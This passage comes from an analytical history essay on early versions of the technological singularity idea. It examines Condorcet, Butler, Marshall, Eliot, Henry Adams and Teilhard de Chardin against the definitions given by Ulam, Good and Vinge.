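# Early versions of the technological singularity idea: Butler, Adams, Teilhard, Turing and Moravec

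## What the singularity idea claims, and Condorcet's early case for accelerating progress

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Those who predict it expect it to come from accelerating technology, from machines more intelligent than people, or from both. Histories of the idea usually start with Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who reported a conversation about it in 1958; I. J. Good, a statistician who in 1965 described machines that design better machines; and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who named it in the 1980s.

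Parts of the idea are older. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet wrote about accelerating progress in the 1790s, and the English writer Samuel Butler wrote about machines succeeding humans in the 1860s. The American historian Henry Adams and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin asked where history's acceleration was heading. In 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to overtake people. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a book in 1988, between Vinge's first short article on the subject and his full essay.

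How much of the singularity idea each of these writers held depends on how it is defined, and Ulam, Good and Vinge defined it slightly differently.

### Ulam, Good and Vinge

Ulam (1958) describes the idea in a single sentence of *John von Neumann*, a long memoir of his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer who had died in February 1957. He recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men used the word. He gives no date or mechanism, and does not mention intelligent machines in this passage. "Singularity" is a mathematical term, which SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* defines as a point where a graphed equation veers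 off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results.

Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good had been making this point in print since a 1951 book review, published the same year as Turing's forecast.

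B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but did not specify how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each would take to design.

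Vinge's first version appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* lists it as the earliest known use of the word in this sense. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a novelist, because a writer who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead now had to imagine a nuclear war in the intervening years.

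Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Once it was driving progress, he saw no reason why it should not create still greater intelligence even faster. He thought von Neumann had meant normal technological progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also thought Good had understood the runaway but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

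Between them the three men made four claims:

- Progress accelerates.
- The acceleration reaches a limit or a break.
- Machines surpass human intelligence.
- Machines improve machines.

Ulam's sentence contains only the claims about acceleration and a break. Good argued that superhuman machines would improve one another and that this would transform society. Vinge made all four claims. They are logically separate, so an earlier writer may well have held one or two without thinking of the rest.

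### Why acceleration alone gives no date

Accelerating progress does not have to reach a break, though it is easy to assume that it must. Suppose some measure of technology starts at 1 and doubles every ten years. Progress accelerates, because each decade adds more than all the decades before it. The measure reaches 1,024 after a century and about 10 to the power 30 after a thousand years, but it is finite at every date.

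Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes ten years, the next five, then two and a half, and so on. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... never exceeds 20, so infinitely many doublings fit within 20 years.

| Year | Doubling every ten years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
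| 20 | 4 | infinite |

The right-hand column follows the smooth curve 20/(20 − t), where t is the year. With steady doubling, the speed of growth is proportional to the level of technology, so twice the technology grows twice as fast. On the right-hand column's curve, growth feeds on itself more strongly. Its speed is proportional to the square of the level, so twice the technology grows four times as fast. Only this curve has a finite-time limit, a date at which the formula reaches infinity.

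Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to a final date. If successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4, and so on, each is shorter than the last, but their sum still grows without limit. A writer who wants a date from acceleration alone therefore has to say how fast the intervals shrink. Henry Adams tried to do so, as did the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, reports that in 1985 Solomonoff described milestones after which AI would approach infinite intelligence in finite time. A formula that reaches infinity on a certain date must stop describing the world by then, so using one does not require expecting a real quantity to become infinite.

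Vinge got a date another way, by extending the trend in computer hardware to the point where machines would match the human brain. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, but it passes any finite level at a time one can calculate. His phrase "exponential runaway" is loose as mathematics, since an exponential has no singularity. The break in his account comes from what happens when machines cross the human level, so he needs the claim about superhuman machines as well as the trend.

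### Condorcet's Sketch

Condorcet (1743–1794) made his name in calculus and then moved into political economy and revolutionary politics. He opposed the execution of Louis XVI, which Prasad gives as a major reason for the warrant against him. He hid in Paris from July 1793 and wrote the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* there. He left on foot on 25 March 1794. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Condorcet, Marie-Jean-Antoine-Nicolas Caritat, Marquis de*, he was under arrest two days later and dead in his cell the next morning. Nobody knows whether he killed himself, was murdered or died naturally. The book, published in 1795, was only the outline of a larger work that was to contain the proofs.

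The *Sketch* divides history into ten epochs, nine past and one still to come. Condorcet begins *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* by arguing that natural scientists can make predictions because the laws of nature are constant. He sees no reason why the human mind should develop less regularly, so he treats the past as a fair guide to the future. This fits poorly with a singularity, which for Vinge is the point where existing models must be discarded.

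Condorcet then considers the objection that, because the mind is limited and the facts of nature may be inexhaustible, what is already known might one day absorb all the mind's powers. He answers that knowledge gets simpler as it grows. Scientists bring many facts under a few general ones, and they find shorter proofs, better instruments and a more exact language. Truths that once took the most strenuous effort come within reach of an ordinary student, even if the intellect itself stays the same. In mechanics, gaining force means losing speed, but he thinks better methods of discovery increase both at once.

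Condorcet argued that scientific progress improves teaching, that better teaching speeds up science, and that the effect of each on the other keeps growing. As an example, he said that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematics than Newton had learned or discovered. He expected much the same of other sciences and of later generations. He also thought that, in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one in fifty of those born with talent received the education to develop it.

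The Newton example shows that teachers can compress what geniuses found, but not that they do so faster than new knowledge accumulates, as the loop requires. If the material a beginner must master grows faster than the textbooks improve, each generation takes longer to reach the frontier and progress slows. Condorcet asserts that simpler methods will always arrive in time, but he measures no rates. The one-in-fifty figure also points to a different sort of gain from the loop's, because educating all the talented would multiply their number about fiftyfold, but only once.

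At the end of the chapter, Condorcet drops his earlier assumption that human beings stay as they are. He expects better medicine, food and housing to lengthen life, perhaps until death comes only from accident or slow decay, and the time between birth and that decay may have no limit that anyone can specify. He suggests that parents may pass improved faculties on to their children, and that education may even alter the physical organisation on which intellect depends.

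Condorcet explains what he means by "no limit", and the passage is the best evidence on whether he foresaw a singularity. "Certainly man will not become immortal", he writes, but the average length of life will go on increasing under one of two laws. It may approach a ceiling without ever reaching it, as a life expectancy that rose from 60 to 80, 90 and 95 years would approach 100. Or it may, "in the immensity of ages", pass every figure one could name. He says that nobody yet knows which law holds, for lifespan or for human improvement in general. Neither law makes lifespan infinite at a particular date. Under the first, growth levels off without a break, and under the second it may be as smooth as steady doubling, or slower.

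The word "perfectibility" can mislead a modern reader, because it suggests absolute perfection more strongly in English than it did in eighteenth-century French. For this reason Keith Michael Baker, who translated the chapter in *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), mostly avoids it and prefers words such as "betterment".

In one place Condorcet comes close to Vinge's unknowable future. He considers whether population might one day outgrow its food supply, and replies that by then people will have knowledge that his contemporaries can hardly imagine. But he then predicts that these people will recognize a duty to give their descendants happiness rather than mere existence, and will limit their numbers accordingly.

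### Prasad's claim and the jury theorem

Prasad makes the much stronger claim that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The mathematics comes from a different book, Condorcet's 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions, which contains the result now called the jury theorem.

The theorem concerns a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives a modern version, which assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than 1/2, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time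 in a group of three and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. In a group of 1,001, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion votes.

The result can fail if either condition is missing. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, pointed out that when each voter is more likely wrong than right, a larger assembly is more likely to decide wrongly. If each of 101 voters has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Independence is even harder to secure. Voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading evidence, and then they tend to make the same mistake. For such reasons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the conclusion that huge groups are infallible "untenable".

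Prasad connects the theorem to the loop in the *Sketch*. Better-educated people have a higher p, and healthier societies have more voters. Both make collective judgements more reliable, and these lead to better teaching and medicine, which raise p and the number of voters again. He calls the approach to certainty "Condorcet's singularity".

The name does not fit the mathematics. The theorem does not involve time. The probability of a correct decision approaches its limit as the group grows without bound, so a group that doubled every ten years would never reach it. That probability also cannot exceed 1. The historian Daston (2007) opens *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* with the figure 0.999993, which Condorcet calculated in 1785 when working out what risk of false conviction a just society could accept. A court that good could improve by only 0.000007. In the example above, the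 first hundred extra voters add 38 percentage points and the next nine hundred add two. These gains shrink, whereas an explosion needs each gain to make the next one larger. Even with perfect certainty about yes-or-no questions, someone would still have to think of the questions, and Condorcet admired Newton for that kind of work.

On the more charitable reading, which may be what Prasad intends, the loop produces the explosion and the theorem only explains why the loop keeps going. But then the mathematical model is largely Prasad's own. Condorcet's chapter on the future argues for the loop from schools, methods and instruments, without the theorem, and gives no equation for how fast the loop runs. He may have meant to supply one in the larger work, which he did not live to write.

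The agents in Condorcet's account are also all people. He expects looms and other machines to make workers more skilful and their work more precise, but he describes no machine that thinks or designs another machine. His argument is a human version of Good's, in which minds improve the means of improving minds. Prasad can call this an intelligence explosion because he defines the hypothesis very broadly, as the possibility that accelerating knowledge and technology will radically change humanity. Condorcet is a remarkably early case under that definition, but he does not meet Good's.

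There is also no sign that Condorcet influenced the later writers. Prasad describes the twentieth-century contributions as independent and attributes this to a lack of translations. The 1785 essay still had no complete English version in 2019. *What is the Singularity?* (Smart, 2001), a short history by an enthusiast, starts with Turing and von Neumann and omits Condorcet. The *Sketch* did find readers quickly. Thomas Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) partly as a reply to it, and the dispute that followed was about food and population size.

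## Samuel Butler on machines as humanity's successors, 1863–1872

Nearly seventy years after Condorcet's *Sketch* appeared, Samuel Butler (1835–1902) argued in a colonial newspaper that machines would take humanity's place.

Butler had given up a career in the Church because he could not in good conscience be ordained, and in 1859 he sailed to New Zealand to farm sheep. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, puts his farm about 90 miles from Christchurch. There he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In December 1862 he defended it in a dialogue in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. A copy reached Darwin, who did not know the author but sent it to an English editor with a note praising its "clear and accurate" view of the theory. The note is in Butler's posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). On 13 June 1863 Butler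 applied Darwin's theory to machines in a letter to *The Press*, signed "Cellarius".

### The letter of 1863

Butler begins *Darwin among the Machines* by comparing the lever, the simplest of machines, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. Machines have developed rapidly compared with animals and plants, and he asks where this development will end. He proposes that machines are a new kingdom of life, which has followed animals as animals followed plants.

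Like other living things, he continues, machines have ancestors and extinct relatives. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day replace clocks altogether. Some machines also have rudimentary organs. Butler's example is the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, a remnant of the flat base that once kept the hot bowl off the table. Animals and plants evolve by natural selection, in which individuals whose variations suit their surroundings tend to survive and pass those variations on. Butler writes that "subservience to the use of man" has played the same role in the development of machines.

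From this he predicts machine succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the dominant beings on Earth. He writes that people are giving machines more strength every day, and a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will serve them as intellect has served humanity. He expects machines to surpass people in power and self-control and to be free of jealousy, avarice and guilt, though he does not quite say that they will be more intelligent.

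Butler predicts that people will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thinks people will probably be better off than in their "present wild state", because the machines will depend on them. Machines cannot eat people, but they will need people to feed them, repair them, deliver their young and turn their corpses into new machines. Butler argues that the loss of human life would be terrible if every animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, and that machines would be just as badly off without people, or worse.

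Butler follows this comfortable picture with an abrupt call for "war to the death" against machines. He says that anyone who wishes humanity well should destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If readers object that this is impossible, he replies that their objection proves they already serve a race of beings that they raised and cannot destroy, and that they accept their servitude.

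Butler doesn't say when machines will take over from people, only that it will happen "in the course of ages" and that they gain ground "day by day". He thinks machines develop faster than animals, but he does not claim in this letter that their development is accelerating. He knows that machinery already helps to make machinery, but in his account people make the improvements. Of the four claims behind the singularity idea, the letter makes only a version of the claim that machines will surpass people.

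### Selection, dependence and kindness

The comparison with evolution works well as a history of design, because machines vary, are copied from earlier machines, compete and die out. *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds an earlier version of the comparison in an 1860 review of Darwin by the American botanist Asa Gray. In Gray's example, owners fit a new rig or rudder to an old boat, builders repeat the changes that work, and the intermediate types disappear.

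Engineers have foresight, which natural selection lacks. An engineer can take a part from an unrelated machine and try it the same week, while a useful variation in a species has to arise by chance. This explains much of why machines developed so much faster than living things, a difference that impressed Butler. It also means that the speed comes from human inventors, rather than from machines as a separate kingdom.

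Selection for usefulness is also closer to breeding than to natural selection. Butler knew about breeding from his own sheep, and in his 1862 dialogue he compared natural selection to the careful culling that improves a flock. Centuries of such culling gave farmers better wool and meat without giving sheep any power over them. If people keep the machines that serve them best, they should likewise get better servants, so the argument needs a further step. Butler hints at one when he mentions self-regulation. Buyers will often prefer machines that need less watching, and so, even if none of them intends it, they end up selecting for the quality that could let machines manage without people.

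His argument from dependence is weaker. By his own account, Britons in 1863 could not have lived without their animals, yet nobody thought the animals ruled them. The men who stoked steam engines took orders from foremen and owners, who had aims of their own, while the engines had none. The servitude Butler describes looks more like the loss of a choice. A country that uses steam power to feed millions of people cannot return to the primeval condition without mass starvation, whoever governs it. That constraint is real, but farming had already imposed a similar one, since those millions could not have given up wheat either. Butler also treats people as equally enslaved whether they cannot destroy their machines or would rather keep them, so no refusal to destroy the machines could count as evidence against his claim.

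Butler's promise that machines will treat people kindly depends entirely on machines needing people, and he contradicts himself about whether they always will. He writes that the reproduction of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he concedes that they may eventually develop reproductive organs, because people have an interest in providing them. People would then be working to remove their own protection. Machines could also come to feed and repair themselves, and Butler offers no other reason for them to keep people at all. Their freedom from jealousy and avarice would not help much, since machines without malice may still be indifferent to people.

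Butler's comparison with horses shows the difficulty with expecting machines to treat humans well because they need them. People fed and stabled horses for as long as they needed them for transport, and bred far fewer once they had motor vehicles. Even while people need an animal, they give it only the care that suits them, as when farmers cull their flocks.

### Machines as limbs

Butler argued the opposite in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "Drunken Night-Thoughts"), which he sent from England after returning there in 1864. *The Press* printed it on 29 July 1865. He writes that it is a mistake to treat machines as creatures in their own right and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind". He blames the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself. He had also criticised himself in 1863, when he wrote in another character to answer a critic of his Darwin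 dialogue.

In Butler's new view, machines are extra limbs. Chance and selection shaped the bodies of animals over millions of years. Then "a wise monkey" picked up a stick, which helped his descendants stand upright and also served them as a weapon and a lever. Using tools enlarged the mind, which then invented more tools. The human being became a "vertebrate machinate mammal", able to add to its body by deliberate choice. Butler treated an umbrella as an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book as part of the memory, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

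This letter comes closer than the first to the idea of accelerating progress. Butler argues that tools keep human life from settling into a fixed state, as the life of bees appears to have done, and that with every century the change in people's physical powers is "greater and greater". But he does not measure this change, and part of his evidence is the crude Victorian belief that Chinese civilisation had stopped changing because it had stopped inventing.

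Butler also notes that people do not share these mechanical limbs equally. Only a rich man can attach a steamship to himself, so Butler suggests, half-seriously, that rich and poor are now the most distinct varieties of the human race. He calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, "the most astonishing organisms" in history.

The limb view better describes the machines of the 1860s. An engine did what its owner wanted, and the limb view draws attention to the owner, whom the first letter leaves out. It also explains the stoker's position without assuming that the engine wants anything.

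The trend toward machines that regulate themselves supports the first letter's view of machines as successors. A limb moves when its owner moves it, but machines depend less and less on people to direct them. The train already fits the limb theory poorly, because none of its five hundred passengers can steer it. If machines came to choose their own actions, calling them limbs would mean little more than that people had built them. Butler's two theories therefore suit different stages of technology, and he never says what would mark the change from one stage to the other.

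Butler did not simply abandon one theory for the other. On 1 July 1865 the *Reasoner*, a London paper, published "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the first letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that he wrote it after "Lucubratio Ebria", although it came out first. Butler later remembered "Lucubratio Ebria" as following the 1863 letter closely. When Primrose (1960), in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, asked *The Press* for its date, the editor mentioned another letter, "From Our Mad Correspondent", printed in September 1863. The scholar Joseph Jones thought Butler had very likely written that one too.

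### The Book of the Machines

Butler put both theories into a novel, *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator crosses a mountain range and finds a country that has given up most of its machinery. Long before, a scholar had persuaded the Erewhonians that machines would supplant them. They destroyed every kind of machine that had been in use for 271 years or less, a cutoff they reached through several compromises. Chapters 23 to 25 present the scholar's treatise, "The Book of the Machines".

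The 1863 letter assumes that machines will have minds, but the scholar in *Erewhon* (1872) argues for it. He points out that the Earth was once a hot, lifeless ball, and that an ignorant observer would have thought it impossible for conscious creatures to come from it. Machines may have little consciousness now, he adds, but molluscs have little too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines can never be conscious because they are not conscious yet, but it gives no positive reason to expect that they will be. Plants have had as long as animals to develop consciousness, yet most people believe they have none.

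The treatise also repairs the weakest point in the 1863 account of reproduction, where Butler had joked about "a fertile union between two steam engines". The scholar asks how many machines have not been systematically produced by other machines. He compares a complicated machine to "a city or society" and suggests that its reproduction may be the work of many specialised machines, as ant colonies leave breeding to a few of their members. He adds that a machine can need outside help and still reproduce, since everyone agrees that clover reproduces even though it needs bees to pollinate it.

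By this standard, the machines of 1872 had a reproductive system, with people as the bees. But the comparison leaves out that engineers also designed each new machine, while bees only carry pollen between clover plants. A group of machines could do without people only if it also handled mining, transport, repair and design.

The scholar explains that people go on putting enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it is in their interest. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, read this as a process driven by market economics, in which machines evolve to live as parasites on their makers. The scholar's explanation supplies the step that was missing in 1863, which is that each improvement pays for itself, though together they lead to an outcome nobody chose.

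The scholar's remedy is milder than Cellarius's. He asks people to destroy only the machines they can spare, because they can no longer live with no machines at all. The Erewhonians did this, so they were not yet slaves by the test of the 1863 letter, which took an inability to destroy machines as proof of servitude.

Butler spends a few pages on a more optimistic theory, in which another Erewhonian replies that machines are extra limbs for humans. But even under this theory, if machines "equalise men's powers", physical weakness will matter less, and the human body may become "purely rudimentary", with machines doing nearly everything.

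### Whether Butler was joking

Some reviewers took the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin. Butler promptly denied this in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called machine succession an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first worked out "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning". He said he had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a clever writer can defend an absurdity by distorting the evidence. His secret target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the order of nature. On 30 May, Samuel Butler assured Darwin that the preface to the second edition would make it clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, dated 9 June, he complained that no reviewer had guessed which book his "specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at.

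Butler had a motive to play down the theory of machine succession, because he admired Darwin and did not want to seem to be laughing at him. But to reassure Darwin he only had to deny that he was mocking natural selection, and he disowned machine succession as well. His later recollections are consistent with this. In 1880 he wrote that he had believed more in the limb theory, but had given it little space in *Erewhon* because machine succession was more amusing. In 1901 he added that the limb theory had led him to his later work on heredity, which he thought "quite sound".

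Not all critics have accepted the denial. According to the web commentary *darwin among the machines*, which shares its title with the 1863 letter, Lewis Mumford thought that readers should discount only the call to destroy all machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats the Erewhonian scholar's words as representative of Butler's own thinking because they grew out of his earlier articles. That reading is hard to reconcile with Butler's letter to Darwin, which calls those articles fun too. The novelist E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence on his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), called Butler "a master of the oblique" who mixed the actual with the impossible until readers could not tell them apart.

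Butler probably believed his theory that machines are extra human limbs, but developed the theory that they would succeed humanity because he enjoyed it. He spent nine years improving the succession argument, and some of the improvements are good. The argument could be sound even if he didn't believe it, and Turing still cited *Erewhon* in 1951. But if Butler didn't believe it, he was not forecasting in the way that Good and Vinge were.

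### Marshall and Eliot

Other Victorians took up the subject within a few years. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described a learning machine to a Cambridge discussion club in a paper called "Ye Machine". Bands connecting its wheels tightened whenever two wheels turned together, so the machine would come to associate one thing with another. Marshall supposed that such machines might make others like themselves, with slight accidental differences, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest. In his account, natural selection acts on the machines directly, without human buyers choosing among them. He also thought a very powerful machine might discover laws that people had not. This idea is closer to Good's than anything in Butler, but it had no public influence because the paper was not published until 1994.

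George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is much closer to *Erewhon*. Her narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They take over unskilled work first and the most intellectual work later, while human bodies grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Butler's Erewhonian scholar fears that machines will become conscious, but Eliot's narrator fears that they will replace people without consciousness. They would carry on "mute orations" and "mute discussions" on a planet where no conscious being was left. If machines replaced people in that way, thinking of them as humanity's heirs would be no comfort.

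Butler thought that George Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* considers it quite possible that she arrived at the ideas independently, since she knew Darwin, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. But it also considers it perhaps likely that she was alluding to *Erewhon*. Her title certainly refers to another novel, Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871). Butler had faced a similar suspicion over that novel, and so many people attributed *Erewhon*'s success to it that he used his second preface to explain that he had finished all but the last twenty pages, and a few inserted sentences, before he saw *The Coming Race* advertised.

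## Henry Adams and Teilhard de Chardin on where history's acceleration leads

Butler thought machines were gaining on people "day by day", but he never tried to measure how fast. The American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918) did try. In his sixties, he came to believe that the power people draw from nature grows according to a law, which might be used to predict when history would change course.

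### Coal, steamships and a comet

Adams (1918) gives his first version of the law in "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams* dated 1904. He measured progress by coal. In the 1918 edition he writes that world output, "in the form of utilized power", doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. This figure reflects the power obtained from coal as well as the tonnage, and he reckoned that the power people got from each ton had risen three- or fourfold over those sixty years.

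With that allowance, his figure holds up well. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie puts world coal consumption, which should be close to output, at 28 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1840 and 480 million in 1900, a seventeenfold rise that implies a doubling about every fifteen years. Multiplying that rise by Adams's factor of three or four shortens the doubling time to about ten years.

His other example was the ocean steamer. In 1905 anyone could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean for a small sum. Halving that figure every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. But he didn't compare the result with any actual ship of 1835, so it only shows what his law implies.

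Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so Adams needed another reason to expect a break, and he found it in the limits of the mind. He thought that average people could no longer follow science in 1900, and that if science went on doubling its complexities every ten years, even mathematics would soon fail. The mind had always managed to react to new forces and might do so again, he wrote, "but it would need to jump".

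Adams pictured the mind as the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun faster and faster, swung round it within hours and flew back the way it had come. A comet slows down after its closest point to the sun, so the image suggests a sharp turn rather than endless acceleration. He also thought the mind might break up like a meteor in the atmosphere, or reach its limits of growth as a plant does. If it survived, he wrote, Americans alive in 2000 would control unlimited power and think "in complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind". This resembles Vinge's impenetrable future, except that Adams expected people to do the thinking.

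Adams wrote in the next chapter that his theory would "verify or disprove itself within thirty years". His schedule required useful power to double three times between 1900 and 1930, an eightfold rise. In the French series, world consumption of coal and oil together only doubled in that period, so each ton of fuel would have had to yield about four times as much useful power to make up the difference. By his own estimate, a gain of that size had taken sixty years before 1900.

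The philosopher William James objected to the method itself. In a letter quoted in Young's *Henry Adams* (2001), he told Adams that fitting a curve to points works only for "what is done and over", because the future may contain genuine novelties. This doesn't rule out all forecasting, since a trend that has held for sixty years is some evidence about the next ten. But Adams was using a trend to predict its own interruption, and sixty years of doubling coal output gave him no evidence about what would come after the doubling stopped.

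### The Rule of Phase

Adams tried again in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909, which his brother Brooks published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams takes the word "phase" from the physical chemistry of Willard Gibbs. Ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and water changes suddenly from one to another when temperature and pressure reach a critical point. Adams treats human thought as such a substance, with the attraction of nature's forces on the mind in place of pressure and acceleration in place of temperature. A phase of history is then a period in which thought keeps one form.

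Adams considered only one change of phase in recorded history beyond dispute. Between 1500 and 1700, Galileo, Bacon, Descartes and others turned European thought from religion towards mechanics. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900 and put all earlier human thought into a single Religious Phase. An Electric Phase had followed, and he expected an Ethereal Phase after it. He named this last phase after the ether, an invisible medium that physicists had thought carried light.

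To date the phases, he used what he called the law of squares, which relates each stage of history to the next as a number is related to its square. The average speed of thought in one phase is the square of its speed in the phase before, as in the series 6, 36, 1,296. The lengths of the phases run the other way, so each lasts the square root of the one before:

- The Religious Phase lasted 300 × 300, or 90,000 years.
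- The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, until 1900.
- The Electric Phase would last √300, which Adams gives as about 17.5 years, until 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, or about four years, until 1921.

Thought would then reach "the limit of its possibilities". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, until 2000, the next two phases would take 20 years and about four and a half years, and thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

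Adams had little evidence for his use of squares. He thought the growth of the nineteenth century looked like the curve of water turning to steam, and he claimed that by any scientific measure, including calories, society's power had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, which would take ten doublings. But the Encyclopédie de l'énergie shows world energy use from all sources rising only about three and a half times in that period. Most people in 1800 burned wood and other plant matter, which still supplied more energy than coal did in 1900. Adams also applied the squares to both the speed of thought in each phase and the length of the phase, although a rule for the speed doesn't determine the length.

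### The square root of 300 years

The dates also depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is not a number of years, just as the square of a length is an area and not a length. Adams got 17.5 years only because he counted in years. If he had counted the Mechanical Phase as 3 centuries, or as about 109,600 days, the same steps would have given quite different dates.

| Unit used | Religious Phase | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
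|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 90,000 years | 300 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 300 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Days | 33 million years | 300 years | 331 days | 18 days | 1900 |

If Adams had measured time in centuries, the Electric Phase would run until 2073, and the Religious Phase would have begun only in 700, after the founding of Islam. If he had used days, both remaining phases would have ended within a year of 1900. No fact about history favours any one of these results, because Adams's law gives no reason to measure time in years rather than in any other unit.

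Even when measured in years, the phases do not converge on a finite date, because repeated square roots of a number greater than 1 approach 1, not zero. After the Ethereal Phase, the next phases would last about 2.04, 1.43, 1.20 and 1.09 years, and later ones would each last just over a year.

Adams stopped his projection at 1921 because he could not conceive of a subtler form of thought than thinking in terms of ether, which he regarded as thought about thought itself, as in pure mathematics and metaphysics. But Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity had made the ether unnecessary to physics in 1905, four years before Adams finished the essay.

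Adams said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he left it to physicists to find the right formula. Young calls the essay "rigid and intellectually negligible" beside the *Education*, but doubts that Adams meant such late papers simply as a joke. Brooks Adams, who knew how much his brother enjoyed paradoxes, insisted that Henry was serious about his philosophy.

Adams also did not commit himself on what would happen at the limit. Thought might come to rest in "an indefinitely long stationary period", as the economist John Stuart Mill had expected of society. In 1904 Adams had treated Mill's idea as a comfort to an older generation that expected force to run short. Or people might master the atom and then forces on a cosmic scale, with results as surprising as the change of water into steam. Only this second outcome resembles a singularity, and the formula gives the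 same date for both.

A year later, Adams turned to decline in *A Letter to American Teachers of History*, which he printed in 1910. He took up the second law of thermodynamics, by which the usable energy in an isolated system decreases. If the whole universe was running down, he argued, historians could not go on teaching as though society were exempt. But the Earth is not isolated, because it receives energy from the sun. The growth in coal power that Adams had measured broke no law of physics, and we cannot predict what society will do in the next century from the eventual running down of the universe.

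### Teilhard's thinking layer

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, accepted that the universe runs down but thought that matter also builds itself up. He based this on a law, which Steinhart (2008) explains in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*. Teilhard held that consciousness always rises with complexity, and that a thing is more complex when it has more parts and when those parts have more, and more varied, links with each other. He supposed that even particles have some rudimentary psyche.

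The law fits part of the history of animals, in which those with larger and more intricate brains have generally had greater mental powers. But this doesn't show that every kind of complexity brings consciousness. A rainforest has an enormous number of parts linked in varied ways, and few people think it has a mind. Teilhard still needed the general law because he wanted to apply it to humanity as a whole.

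In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, a paper of January 1947, Teilhard de Chardin argued that human evolution had reversed the older pattern in which animal groups branch apart as they evolve. In his view, human branches fold back together because people can reflect and communicate. People inherit physical traits through genes and knowledge through schools and libraries, and their machines increasingly form one worldwide mechanism. He called this layer of connected human thought around the Earth the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind.

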